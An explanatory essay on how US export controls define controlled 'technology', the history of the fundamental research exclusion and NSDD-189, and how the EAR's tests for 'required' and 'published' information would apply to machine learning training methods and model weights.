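# Export-control definitions of technology and the fundamental research exclusion as precedents for controlling machine learning research

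## How US export controls reach scientific information

Export controls are laws that require government permission to send certain goods, software or information abroad. The United States controls weapons and many "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, lasers, encryption software and advanced chips. It also controls some of the knowledge needed to make and use them. A manufacturing method or a piece of source code can therefore be an export, and an engineer can export it without leaving the office. However, most published work and most university research remain free of these controls under a policy that President Ronald Reagan's administration settled in 1985, after several years of argument with scientists.

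### Licences and the Commerce Control List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The previous statute, from 1979, had lapsed, and presidents had used emergency powers to keep the EAR in force for most of the time since 1994. The 2018 act gave the regulations a permanent basis and directed the government to look for "emerging and foundational technologies" that might need control. The State Department runs a separate regime for arms, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and nuclear technology has its own agencies and statutes.

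Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, everything in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is, is "subject to the EAR" unless an exclusion applies. Some foreign-made goods are also covered, if they contain enough controlled US content or were made with certain US technology. Being subject to the EAR means only that BIS has jurisdiction over an item. Even a pencil is subject to the EAR, but other parts of the regulations determine whether exporting it requires a licence.

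An export licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Exporters classify the item using the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). For example, 5D002 covers encryption software and 5E002 covers encryption technology. The 5 stands for telecommunications and information security, the D for software and the E for technology. Each entry also gives the reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism, which the exporter checks against a chart of countries. The same item may need a licence for China but not for Canada. Even when the chart indicates that a licence is needed, an exception in the regulations may remove the requirement.

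Items that are subject to the EAR but are not on the Commerce Control List are classified as EAR99. Most ordinary commercial goods are EAR99 and seldom need a licence, but an exporter still needs one to send them to an embargoed country or a blacklisted recipient, or for a forbidden use.

Much of the list comes from international agreement. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, is a group of about 40 states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items. It cannot bind its members, and each applies the lists through its own law. Its Cold War predecessor, the Coordinating Committee known as COCOM, worked in much the same way. Wallerstein (1982), in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, described COCOM as a gentleman's agreement with no means of enforcement, in which every decision had to be unanimous. Wassenaar kept the rule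 of consensus, so every member must agree before a badly worded entry can be corrected.

### When sharing information counts as exporting it

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define "technology" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. The know-how behind a device is technology, while the device is a commodity. Information outside this definition is not subject to the EAR, which means that much scientific information never has to be checked against the control list.

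Controlled technology can be exported in several ways. Mailing a drawing or emailing a file abroad is an export. BIS also counts the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, which can happen without a file being sent or anything crossing a border. A release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals the technology, or when someone exchanges the technology with a foreign person in speech or writing, so a tour of a production line or a phone call can be a release. Using a password or decryption key to give another person access to controlled technology requires the same authorization as sending that person the technology directly.

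A release to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which BIS treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a postdoctoral researcher in Boston, an Indian citizen on a work visa, reads controlled source code on a colleague's screen, the colleague has exported the code to India and needs a licence if emailing it there would have needed one. If the researcher had been born in Iran and had since become a Canadian citizen, the export would be to Canada. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose, so the rule does not apply to conversations among them. It also does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs but a person cannot easily read.

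Applied without limits, this rule would affect nearly every American laboratory, since few have no foreign students. A set of exclusions prevents this. BIS excludes from the EAR any information that is "published", which broadly means available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, along with the contents of patents and of university catalogue courses. It also excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. This last provision, the fundamental research exclusion, originated in a dispute over Soviet scientists.

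### The disputes over Soviet access to American science

For most of the Cold War, export controls dealt mainly with hardware, and the government protected sensitive information by classifying it. In 1976 a Defense Department task force under J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, argued that export controls should focus on know-how instead, because a rival who learns how to design and manufacture a machine can keep making more, rather than having only the one it bought. As Wallerstein recounts, Congress took up the task force's idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which called for a list of militarily critical technologies. The Pentagon's version ran to hundreds of pages, and part of it was secret, so some of the people it affected could not read all of it.

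The National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) listed further reasons for officials to worry: the American lead in some military technologies seemed to be shrinking, research in fields such as microelectronics was now very close to its applications, and the détente of the 1970s had multiplied contacts with the Soviet bloc. Private companies were also paying for much of the dual-use research, which made the government's older tools, classification and the terms of its own research contracts, less effective, but export controls apply whoever pays.

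The first clash came in February 1980, when the government told the American Vacuum Society that it would need an export licence to admit scientists from communist countries to its upcoming international conference on bubble memory, a magnetic form of data storage. The society had to "disinvite" several of them, Physics Today reported in June 1981. Also in February 1980, the State Department denied visas to eight Soviet scientists who had planned to attend a meeting on fusion research. That autumn FBI agents questioned the organisers of another Vacuum Society symposium to find out whether it was "open". The Commerce Department considered a meeting open if anyone could attend and the material had appeared or would appear in the open literature. The symposium passed because it was one of the few for which the society published proceedings.

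Universities had similar trouble with visitors. The Commerce Department warned Cornell that it must guarantee that an East European guest of its electrical engineering department would learn only what was already public, and that discussing any government- or industry-sponsored research with the guest would require a licence. Cornell thought the condition unfair and hard to enforce, and withdrew the invitation, although no official had forbidden the visit. Critics quoted by Physics Today feared that even rules allowing legitimate exchange would frighten people out of it in this way. The State Department denied that the revisions it was then proposing to the arms regulations would tighten restrictions on universities, and said that academics had misread them.

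In December 1980, the director of the Pentagon's programme on very high speed integrated circuits suggested in a memorandum that the government might use export controls to regulate the release of unclassified research results, and that only citizens and immigrants should work on the projects it funded. The presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California wrote back in protest. According to Wallerstein, they argued that the only realistic way to contain such research was to classify the whole programme, but that this would be self-defeating, since most universities would not do classified work and their scientists would sooner change fields.

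In April 1982 customs officers confiscated a computer tape of the *Science Citation Index*, a published catalogue of scientific papers, on its way to the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. They objected to the export of the tape's technology, not the information on it. The largest incident came in August 1982, at an optical engineering symposium in San Diego with Soviet visitors present. The Defense Department intervened days before the sessions, and speakers withdrew more than 150 of 626 papers. The National Academy of Sciences noted that most of the withdrawn papers came from government employees or from work the department had funded. The department could have reviewed them months earlier. The episode is better evidence of confusion over who was to review what, and when, than of a general campaign against academic speech.

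### The Corson report

By then a panel of the National Academy of Sciences was already studying the problem. The Defense Department had helped set it up early in 1982 and paid part of the cost. Its chairman was Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell, and its 19 members included university presidents, industrialists, a former director of the National Security Agency and a former under secretary of defense. The members received three secret-level intelligence briefings, and six of them attended two more at a higher level. According to the front matter of its report, the panel's instructions listed a few fields it might examine closely, including artificial intelligence, cryptology and high-speed circuits.

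The panel agreed with the government that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, much of it of direct military use, and that the Soviet government was giving intelligence assignments to some of its exchange visitors. But it found a strong consensus that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the loss. This judgement compared leakage from research with leakage by other routes, and it rested partly on classified evidence that outsiders could not check. It also applied only to conditions in 1982, and the panel expected campus research to move closer to military applications, which would make universities more useful targets for Soviet intelligence. The panel was most concerned about the know-how that a visitor picks up over a long stay in a research project, which is harder to get from a journal article.

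The National Academy of Sciences panel weighed this small loss against the harm controls would do. Restrictions would slow research, weaken the training of new scientists and cut the United States off from useful findings elsewhere. They would also not hold for long, because Soviet intelligence had many other channels and universities had no means of tracking who shared information with whom. The panel's best-known conclusion was that "security by accomplishment" was preferable to security by secrecy. On this view, a country that stays ahead by doing research faster can let rivals read the results. When Corson died thirty years later, the Federation of American Scientists (2012) recalled the report as a landmark and highlighted the same phrase.

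The argument for openness depends on the publishing country gaining more from the exchange than its rival does. The panel was comparing the United States with the Soviet Union, which trailed it in most of science and had difficulty using published research to develop weapons. Openness might not favor the United States against a rival of equal strength. The panel concentrated on the Soviet case and noted that other countries needed separate study.

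The panel advised that most university research should carry no restrictions, but that the government should consider classifying work that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. It used four criteria to define a small "gray area" between the two. For government-funded work in that area, it would accept mild terms in the research contract. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from taking part directly, and researchers could send a manuscript to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time. The agency would then have 60 days to ask for changes but could not order them. The panel advised specifically against using the EAR or the ITAR for this purpose. It thought the existing export rules were vague in their reach and hard to understand.

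### The 1985 directive, NSDD-189

The administration took three years to settle its own position. It did so in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), dated 21 September 1985. The policy section is a single paragraph. The background section repeats the Corson panel's finding that universities were a minor contributor to the loss of technology, though with the warning that a more significant problem might develop as universities, government and industry worked more closely together.

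The directive first defines fundamental research, the work it protects, as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly within the scientific community. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results people ordinarily keep back for commercial or security reasons. The test depends on whether researchers customarily publish their results, not on the subject of the research or its possible danger, and applied work qualifies as readily as basic work. This made the definition easy for a university to apply, but it also meant that a result with grave military uses would count as fundamental if it came from a field where people publish.

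The general rule is that the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". This is a strong preference but not a guarantee, since someone has to decide what is possible.

The directive requires agencies to use classification when national security calls for control over federally funded fundamental research. Each agency must decide whether the work needs classifying before it awards a grant or contract, and must review its awards periodically. If the agency does not classify the work, nobody may restrict how the researchers conduct or report it, with one exception. The five university presidents had made nearly the same demand in their protest, that the government classify research or leave it alone. The White House went further than the Corson panel by leaving out the panel's gray area of contract terms short of classification.

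Classification appealed to universities because the decision is clear and comes early, so a university knows before it signs whether the work is secret and can decline it. The government also has to identify the sensitive projects, instead of leaving every researcher to guess. Lewis Branscomb, the chief scientist of IBM, welcomed NSDD-189 on these grounds in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (Physics Today, November 1985). But the government can generally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that others produce for it. It mostly cannot classify research that a private company pays for and carries out on its own, with atomic energy and secret patents as the main exceptions. The classification rule in NSDD-189 accordingly covers only federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. Branscomb read the directive's general principle of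 openness as also covering non-proprietary research in corporate laboratories. The wording of the principle allows this reading, but the directive's statement of purpose counts against it because it mentions only federally funded research.

### The exception for statutes

The policy paragraph bars restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export control law rests on statutes. A contributor to Physics Today noticed this at once and described the clause as a second, subtler "out" for agencies, after classification itself. The government might still restrict a project under the EAR or the ITAR even if it had not classified it.

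*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, more bluntly called the clause a loophole. It noted that the memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive stressed that agencies kept their power to control unclassified information where Congress had expressly provided for it, but did not mention using that power cautiously. The memorandum is fairly good evidence that the clause was more than legal boilerplate. When the White House (1985) announced the policy publicly on 27 September, it repeated the exception word for word but described the aim simply as keeping unclassified research free and open.

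NSDD-189 does not by itself keep export controls away from fundamental research. It states presidential policy to the agencies, and a later president can withdraw it without asking Congress. In practice, researchers rely on the exclusion in the EAR, and Branscomb was right to say in 1985 that attention should move to the Commerce Department's drafting of its own rules. The exclusion that came out of that process remains in today's regulations, with a working test that differs somewhat from the directive's. Its legal standing is modest, because BIS explains in the opening section of its rules on scope that these rules define only how far it has exercised its statutory authority, not the limits of that authority. The exclusion therefore covers power that BIS has chosen not to use, and BIS could change it by amending the regulation. The First Amendment would still set some outer limit on controls,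 as the Corson panel pointed out, but the directive does not specify that limit.

Later administrations have kept the policy. The clearest statement came on 1 November 2001, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, when Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, answered a letter from the former defense secretary Harold Brown. In her reply, *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189* (2001), she restated the Corson panel's argument, calling open and collaborative basic research the key to American technological preeminence. The administration was about to review the export controls that affect basic research, and Rice wrote that "in the interim" NSDD-189 "shall remain in effect", a more guarded commitment than people who cite it sometimes suggest. The directive has long outlasted that interim. In March 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the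 Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), still described it as current, but warned universities that its premise was under growing pressure because of China.

### Why the question arises for machine learning

Training a capable AI model takes a lot of computing power, and the amount depends on the algorithms. A better training method lets a developer get the same result from fewer chips, or a stronger model from the same number. A limit on computing power alone therefore constrains developers less as research advances, so some proposals to limit AI training would also limit research on algorithms. Some of that research is published openly, and some stays inside companies. A rule against it would have to define which information it covers, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) already contain detailed tests for doing that with other technologies.

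## Deciding whether research information is controlled technology

A compliance officer is the person at a company or university who decides what its staff may send abroad or show to foreign colleagues. For a piece of information, the officer has five questions to answer, in this order:

1. Is it "technology" or "software", as the EAR define those words?
2. Is it already public?
3. Did it arise from fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish?
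4. Which entry on the Commerce Control List, if any, describes it?
5. Does sending it to this destination and this recipient, for this use, require a licence?

The order matters because the officer can often stop early. Information that is neither technology nor software is outside the EAR. BIS also excludes public technology and software, except some published encryption software, and the results of fundamental research. If information is outside the EAR, it doesn't matter how closely it matches an entry on the control list. For information that a company or laboratory keeps to itself, the outcome depends mostly on the definition of technology and on the control list.

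### What counts as technology

BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, defines technology as information "necessary" for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The item can be a physical commodity, software or other technology. The information can take any form, including a formula, a table, a drawing or a conversation. The glossary defines software separately as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A researcher's whiteboard explanation of a training algorithm may therefore be technology, while the code that implements the algorithm is software.

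The EAR also defines "development", "production" and "use". Development covers all stages before serial production, such as design research, design concepts, and the assembly and testing of prototypes. Production covers all production stages, such as product engineering, manufacture, assembly, inspection and quality assurance. Because design research is part of development, calling a project "research" does not take its results out of the EAR.

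"Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and BIS takes the "and" literally. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a final rule that rewrote many of these terms, kept BIS's long-standing policy that an entry controlling technology for the "use" of an item covers information only if all six activities are present. A manual that explains only how to operate a machine therefore falls outside such an entry. Other entries name single activities, such as repair, and cover information about that activity alone. The operating manual is still technology in the general sense, because the general definition joins the activities with "or".

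During the same rulemaking, four commenters asked BIS to replace "necessary" with "required" in the definition of technology. BIS refused because "required" is a narrower term that describes technology on the control list, and the EAR also cover technology that is not on the list. "Necessary" therefore helps determine what falls under BIS's jurisdiction, while "required", the only one of the two terms that the glossary defines, helps determine what the list controls.

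Some information about an item falls outside the EAR, such as the non-proprietary system descriptions that the 2016 rule excluded. Five commenters argued that some proprietary descriptions should be excluded too. BIS replied that whether the possessor would readily share a technology with competitors is "a fairly reliable test" of whether the EAR apply. By that test, an AI company's private notes on how to train its next model are very likely technology, but a general remark that models tend to improve with more data is not.

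### How the control list reaches information

The General Technology Note, which accompanies the control list, links information to the list. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774—General Technology and Software Notes*, the list controls technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of listed items, "according to the provisions in each Category". Because control depends on the provisions in each category (one of the list's ten broad divisions, such as electronics or computers), the note does not impose a control by itself. The officer still has to find a technology entry that names the items whose know-how it covers. For example, 5E002 covers technology for the development, production or use of the encryption equipment in 5A002 and a few neighbouring entries, and of certain listed encryption software.

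BIS therefore usually controls information through its tie to a listed item, and never by scientific topic alone. The list has no entry for cryptography or machine learning as a field. Design data for a listed encryption device may need a licence, but a cryptographer's unpublished theorem may have no connection to any listed product. Some technology entries describe information directly, including the 2025 entry for AI model weights, which covers a particular kind of file rather than a field of study.

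This design makes the officer's job manageable, because an engineer can usually say what a piece of information helps to make but would find it much harder to say whether a whole field is dangerous. The drawback is that the list cannot cover information until BIS has listed an item that the information is used for. Research done years before any product exists has no such item, and a technique that helps with thousands of products isn't tied to any one of them. The EAR do control know-how, as the Bucy task force wanted, but they mostly define it by what people make with it.

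### What "required" leaves out

The word "required" keeps the controls from covering everything an engineer needs to know to make a listed item, such as the algebra a chip designer uses. In BIS's glossary, it refers only to the portion of technology or software that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

BIS explains the phrase with an example. Suppose the list controls a product if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production technologies A, B and C allow a manufacturer to reach 399 MHz at most. With D and E as well, the manufacturer can reach 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required". A, B and C remain uncontrolled, even though the manufacturer uses them to make the controlled product and may be unable to make it without them. "Required" is therefore much narrower in the EAR than in everyday use, and covers only the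 technology that raises a product to the controlled level.

BIS treats modified products the same way. In the 2016 rule, it described a company that makes a switch for civil aircraft and later modifies it for military aircraft. The technology common to both switches stays under the lightly controlled civil entry, and only the additional or different technology for the military version falls under the stricter one.

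Even a trivial detail can count as required technology if it is peculiar to the controlled item. Some entries, such as the one for certain aircraft "specially designed" for a military use, have no performance figure. Under a note in the glossary, any technology peculiar to making the aircraft military is then required, "regardless of significance". An important method can fail to qualify if everyone in the industry also needs it for ordinary products.

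Under the same definition, however, required technology "may be shared by different products". The General Technology Note similarly keeps required technology controlled even when it also applies to a product "controlled at a lower level". If technology D also improves a 300 MHz product, it is still required for the 400 MHz one. Otherwise a company could remove almost any technology from control by finding a harmless use for it.

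These two principles are reasonably compatible in BIS's example, where D and E matter at exactly one point on the scale. Many real improvements apply across the whole scale. A process that makes every chip 10% faster would take a 300 MHz chip to 330 MHz, well below the threshold, and a 380 MHz chip to 418 MHz, above it. The process looks like D for a manufacturer starting at 380 MHz and like A for one starting at 300 MHz, and the definition does not specify which comparison counts.

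BIS's definition of "specially designed", which applies to goods and software, also uses the phrase "peculiarly responsible", and BIS illustrates it with a garage door opener. The opener sends an encoded signal, and someone could use such a signal to set off an explosive charge. But the opener is not peculiarly responsible for the functions of a listed detonating device, because its range is short and its encoding simple. A device with a longer range, advanced encoding and signals specific to blasting caps would be peculiarly responsible for them. BIS describes the difference as a "direct and proximate causal relationship that is central or special" to the controlled function. This suggests that information is not "required" just because it could contribute to a listed item, although BIS wrote the passage about equipment.

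### The definition that BIS proposed and dropped

In its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2015), the draft of the 2016 rule, BIS tried to define "peculiarly responsible" directly, because exporters kept asking what it meant. The proposal had a "catch and release" structure. It began by catching anything used in the development, production, use or upkeep of any item subject to the EAR. It then released whatever met one of several conditions. In simplified form, information was free if:

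- the Commerce Department had ruled that it was;
- it was identical to information used with a product already in production that was EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lightest kind of control;
- its developers had meant it for general purposes, with no particular product in mind;
- its developers had known it would serve both listed products and unlisted or lightly controlled ones, or only products in the last two groups.

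The existing definition requires the officer to work out how a technology affects a product's performance. The proposal would have had the officer look mostly at what the developers intended and which other products used the same information. Companies can often document these facts more easily than they can settle an argument about causation. But the proposal initially covered information used with any item subject to the EAR, which includes nearly every product in the country, and left the exporter to find an exclusion that applied.

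Two commenters supported the proposed definition but wanted changes. Twelve others objected that it was confusing and dramatically expanded the existing controls. BIS agreed with the twelve and dropped the definition from the 2016 rule. It kept the core of the old definition of "required", added three explanatory notes, and removed references to four categories of the list, which might have suggested that the definition applied only to them. To address "peculiarly responsible", BIS changed the end of the 400 MHz example to state that D and E are "peculiarly responsible" for making the controlled product and are "thus" required. BIS said that this change defined the phrase while guaranteeing that the scope would not expand. The change did avoid the expansion, but it is a thin definition because it consists of a single example about a product with one numerical threshold.

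### An invented example: a cheaper training method

In a hypothetical case, a US company discovers a method that trains AI models to the same quality with one third of the computation. The method works equally well for small and large models. The company has not published it and does not intend to, so neither the exclusion for published information nor the one for fundamental research applies. One of its engineers wants to explain the method to a colleague in Singapore.

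The method is almost certainly technology, even though the company could make the same model the old way with three times the computation. If that alternative meant the method was not "necessary" for making any model, no improvement that merely saves money would count as technology, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of production that includes product engineering. BIS's rule of thumb also supports treating the method as technology, since the company would not readily share it with competitors.

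The officer next has to identify the item that the method serves. The method runs on advanced chips, many of which are on the control list, but it does not help anyone design or manufacture a chip. At most it concerns a chip's operation, which is only one of the six activities in "use". The trained model is a better candidate. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that added model weights to the list, describes how developers design a model's architecture and write it as code. They then train the model by adjusting its weights until its outputs improve, so the training method produces the weights.

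According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, control-list entry 4E091 covers a model's weights if the developer has not released them and training used 10^26 or more operations. BIS's glossary still referred readers to the entry in August 2026. The example uses the entry as written and does not address whether BIS enforces it.

An entry that controls weights does not automatically control the know-how for developing them. The General Technology Note applies through technology entries that name the items they relate to, as 5E002 names encryption equipment and software. 4E091 is itself a technology entry, but the technology it lists is the weights. Unless another entry covers technology for developing those weights, no entry covers the method, and the officer does not need to decide whether the information is "required". BIS's reasons for the rule support this result. It chose to control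 chips and weights, and explained that weights are valuable partly because basic architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer. That reasoning is weaker for a secret method that nobody outside the company has worked out, but it suggests that BIS was not trying to control training methods.

But if BIS added an entry for technology required to develop the weights covered by 4E091, the officer would have to decide whether a method that helps with models of every size is required for those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

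There is a case that the method is controlled technology. The company will use it to train models above the threshold, where it saves the most money. Under the definition, different products can share required technology, so the method's usefulness for small models does not exempt it. The purpose of the control also supports this reading. BIS listed these weights because it feared what the most capable models could do, and a method that cuts the cost of capability to a third adds more to that danger than most of what an engineer could disclose.

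The case for saying no starts from the entry's measure, the number of operations used in training. More chips or more time would help a developer reach 10^26 operations, whereas the method reduces the number needed. A model that used to take 1.5 × 10^26 operations now takes 5 × 10^25, so its weights drop out of the entry although the model is just as good. It would be odd to call a method peculiarly responsible for exceeding a threshold when it lets developers stay below it. The method also resembles technologies A, B and C, and the know-how common to the two aircraft switches, because developers on both sides of the threshold use it in the same way.

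The second reading is more faithful to the text. The first relies on the purpose of the control, but the definition refers to controlled performance levels, characteristics and functions, not to the reasons for controlling them. The answer depends heavily on how the entry is written, though. If the threshold were a score on a capability test, a developer with a fixed number of chips might pass it only because of the new method, which for that developer would look much more like D or E. A different kind of technique could also be "required" under the existing threshold. If training runs tended to fail as they approached 10^26 operations, a technique that prevented only those failures would be peculiarly responsible for enabling a model to reach the threshold.

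The definition that BIS proposed and then dropped would also have released the method from control, for a different reason. The company knew during development that the method would serve models on both sides of the threshold, and the proposal released information developed with that knowledge, provided that the smaller models were unlisted or lightly controlled. A rival that developed the same method solely for its largest models might not have qualified, so two companies could have held identical information under different rules.

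An officer who remains unsure can ask BIS for a classification. BIS will reply with the entry that describes the item or with a finding that it is EAR99. The reply is not a ruling that the information is subject to the EAR, so the officer still has to work out whether an exclusion applies.

### Unlisted know-how and the rules that still apply

If no entry on the list describes the training method, it is EAR99, like other unlisted items under BIS's jurisdiction. The method can be "necessary" for making a model, and so come under the EAR, without being "required" for anything on the list. One commenter on the 2015 proposal asked BIS to restore an old note stating that unlisted technology is EAR99. BIS agreed with the point but saw no need to change the regulations, and promised to cover it in its published FAQs.

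The company's engineer can therefore probably explain the method to the colleague in Singapore without a licence, but embargoes and the EAR's end-user and end-use controls still apply (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

The end-user rules concern who receives the technology. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutions and people to whom exports need a licence, and for many of them the requirement extends to EAR99 items. It can also issue orders barring a person or company from taking part in exports. If the Singapore colleague worked for a listed company, the engineer might need a licence to describe the method to them, even though describing it to almost anyone else would not require one.

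The end-use rules restrict even unlisted technology when the exporter knows that the recipient will use it for certain purposes, including nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons. As BIS noted in its 2015 proposal, "knowledge" includes an awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. An engineer who has good reason to think that a foreign laboratory will use the training method to design a missile therefore cannot avoid the restriction by not asking.

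The EAR generally do not regulate services as such, so an American who advises a foreign laboratory using only public methods needs no licence for the advice. In 2016 BIS described two exceptions, which can apply even when no controlled technology is involved. First, Americans need a licence for work of any kind that supports certain missile, chemical weapons or biological weapons activities abroad, and BIS has since extended this rule to further activities. Second, the EAR prohibit servicing an item subject to them in connection with a past, present or intended violation.

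## Deciding whether information is already public

After deciding that information is technology or software, an officer next decides whether it is already public. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, in BIS's *Part 734*, unclassified technology or software is "published", and therefore outside the EAR, when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This applies regardless of the subject or the harm a reader could do with the information. BIS makes two exceptions, for encryption software and for certain files used to make firearms, which can remain controlled even on a public website.

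### What counts as published

The section gives several examples of how information can be published: subscriptions open to anyone, libraries open to the public, unlimited distribution at a conference or trade show that interested people can generally attend, and any other unlimited distribution, including posting on a public website. Information released in other ways can also qualify as published.

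Information can be public even if readers must pay for it, as with a journal subscription. When BIS rewrote the definition in 2016, it explained that copyright and ordinary property rights in a physical copy do not count as restrictions on sharing the information. A confidentiality agreement does count, because it stops the recipient from passing on the information itself.

Some commenters thought this too generous. One observed that a company could apparently remove technology from control just by releasing it to the public. Another called internet posting a "loophole", because the site might be obscure and the rule sets no minimum time for the posting to stay up. BIS replied that published technology is not subject to the EAR, and kept the wording. The owner of a secret process may therefore need a licence to email it to one foreign customer but not to post it online for everyone. That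 is a strange result if the aim is to keep information from rivals, but it follows from controlling private transfers while leaving publication alone. The State Department had proposed a stricter rule for arms data, which would have required people to get permission before making it public. BIS received thirty comments opposing that provision, although its own draft contained no such requirement.

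The definition also does not require the person who posts the information to have any right to it. When a commenter raised this, BIS agreed and said that other laws deal with such cases. Under this wording, a stolen file posted for anyone to download could count as published. This matters more for model weights, which a thief can take as a set of files, than for a manufacturing process that depends partly on what a factory's staff know.

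### Manuscripts that are not yet public

Researchers usually share work before it is public, and the section allows for this. It covers submitting a manuscript, presentation, computer-readable dataset, formula, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge", as long as the author intends the information to become publicly available if accepted. The author may send it to co-authors, to the editors or reviewers of a journal, magazine or newspaper, to researchers conducting fundamental research, or to the organisers of an open conference. Co-authors, editors and reviewers may be foreign.

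The test is the author's intention when sending the work, so a later rejection does not turn the submission into an unlicensed export. But an author who then decides to keep the work secret can no longer rely on this provision when sending it to someone else. A company also cannot use the provision for a private technical report by calling the recipients reviewers, because it does not intend to make the report public. Intention is hard for an outsider to check, so an officer would want some evidence of it, such as a submission record or a dated plan to publish.

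### Applying the test to machine learning

A preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, is published as soon as anyone can download it. Drafts that the authors exchanged beforehand also fall outside export controls if the authors already meant to publish.

Code in a public repository is published in the same way. An open-source licence that requires users to credit the authors does not change this, because that requirement rests on copyright. The exclusion covers only what is in the repository. If a company posts the code for running a model but keeps the training code private, the training code is not published.

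Model weights that anyone can download and pass on are published as well. If the developer approves each applicant and forbids them to share the files, the weights are not published, even if thousands of people have copies. Many weights come with a licence that allows sharing but bans certain uses. These weights probably count as published, because section 734.7 refers to restrictions on dissemination, not on use, though BIS did not discuss such licences in 2016.

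Publishing a paper makes public only the information it contains. Suppose the company with the cheaper training method publishes a paper that reports the savings and the general idea but leaves out the one adjustment that makes the method work. Anyone may discuss the paper, but the adjustment remains unpublished technology, and an engineer who explains it to a foreign reader is releasing it. Whether that release needs a licence still depends on the control list, the recipient and the use.

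Information offered through a paid online service may or may not count as published. If a service sells subscribers a library of training methods, accepts anyone who pays and lets them repeat what they read, the methods are published. A company that sells access to a model running on its own servers has not published the weights, because customers receive only the model's answers. Whether such access itself needs a licence is a separate question, which came into dispute in 2026.

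### The exception for encryption software

Under section 734.7(b), published encryption software in entry 5D002 remains subject to the EAR, with two exceptions. Public source code is exempt if it meets the conditions of section 742.15(b), and public object code is exempt if its source code meets them. Since 2021, those conditions have required the publisher to notify the government of the code's location only if the code uses non-standard cryptography, which broadly means proprietary or unpublished methods. Most open-source encryption software is therefore not subject to the EAR today. The restriction on published software has never covered encryption technology, so a published paper explaining an algorithm is treated like any other published paper.

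The exception was much stricter when BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, introduced it in 1996. American intelligence agencies read foreign communications, and officials feared that good encryption would make this harder. The State Department had treated encryption software as a munition, and President Bill Clinton moved control of the non-military kind to the Commerce Department. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that the new rules denied encryption software the usual exclusions for public material and fundamental research. They also counted posting it online as an export, unless the poster took adequate precautions against foreign access.

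Printed matter was outside the EAR, so a book of encryption source code needed no licence, but the same code on a floppy disk did. The government's reason was that code on a disk is easier to use than code on a page, but anyone could type in or scan the printed code. Officials therefore reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, which left authors unsure whether even a book was exempt. A note in Part 734 still distinguishes between printed and electronic encryption code. Anyone drafting a control on public information based on its medium has to decide how to handle easy conversion from one medium to another, and extending the control to the second medium brings it closer to a ban on books.

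The surviving notice requirement is a milder way to regulate public information, because the government learns what is circulating without stopping anyone from reading it. It would do little about a publication that was dangerous as soon as it appeared.

### The exception for firearm files

Under Section 734.7(c), software or technology for producing certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, remains export-controlled when someone posts it online in an electronic format "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment. The frame or receiver is the part that holds the firing mechanism. The rule's two examples of formats are G-code, which directs a machine's movements, and AMF, which describes an object's shape.

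The dispute behind this exception began in 2013, when Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for a plastic single-shot pistol called the Liberator. The State Department, which then treated such files as controlled arms data, told the company to take them down. The company sued in 2015, and in 2018 the department settled, agreeing to allow the files online. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change. In 2020 the government moved many non-military firearms from the arms regulations to the EAR. Under the ordinary rule on publication, anyone could then have removed a firearm file from control by posting it, so BIS added the exception.

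This exception is narrower than the original encryption rule. It names particular firearms entries, a function and a way of distributing the file, and it does not cover gun manuals, histories or most drawings. An officer can check most of these conditions by examining the file. However, the text does not say how much conversion a "ready" file may still need. Some must be allowed, because a printer's software normally has to convert an AMF file into machine instructions. The wording also covers only internet posting, so it does not clearly apply to a file that someone hands out on memory sticks at an open trade show, which would otherwise count as publication.

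The approach works because a firearm file provides most of what is needed to make one identifiable object. Few machine learning papers provide as much. A researcher who reads about a better training method still has to write the code, gather the data and find the computing power. Downloadable weights are closer to a firearm file, since a user can run them with standard software.

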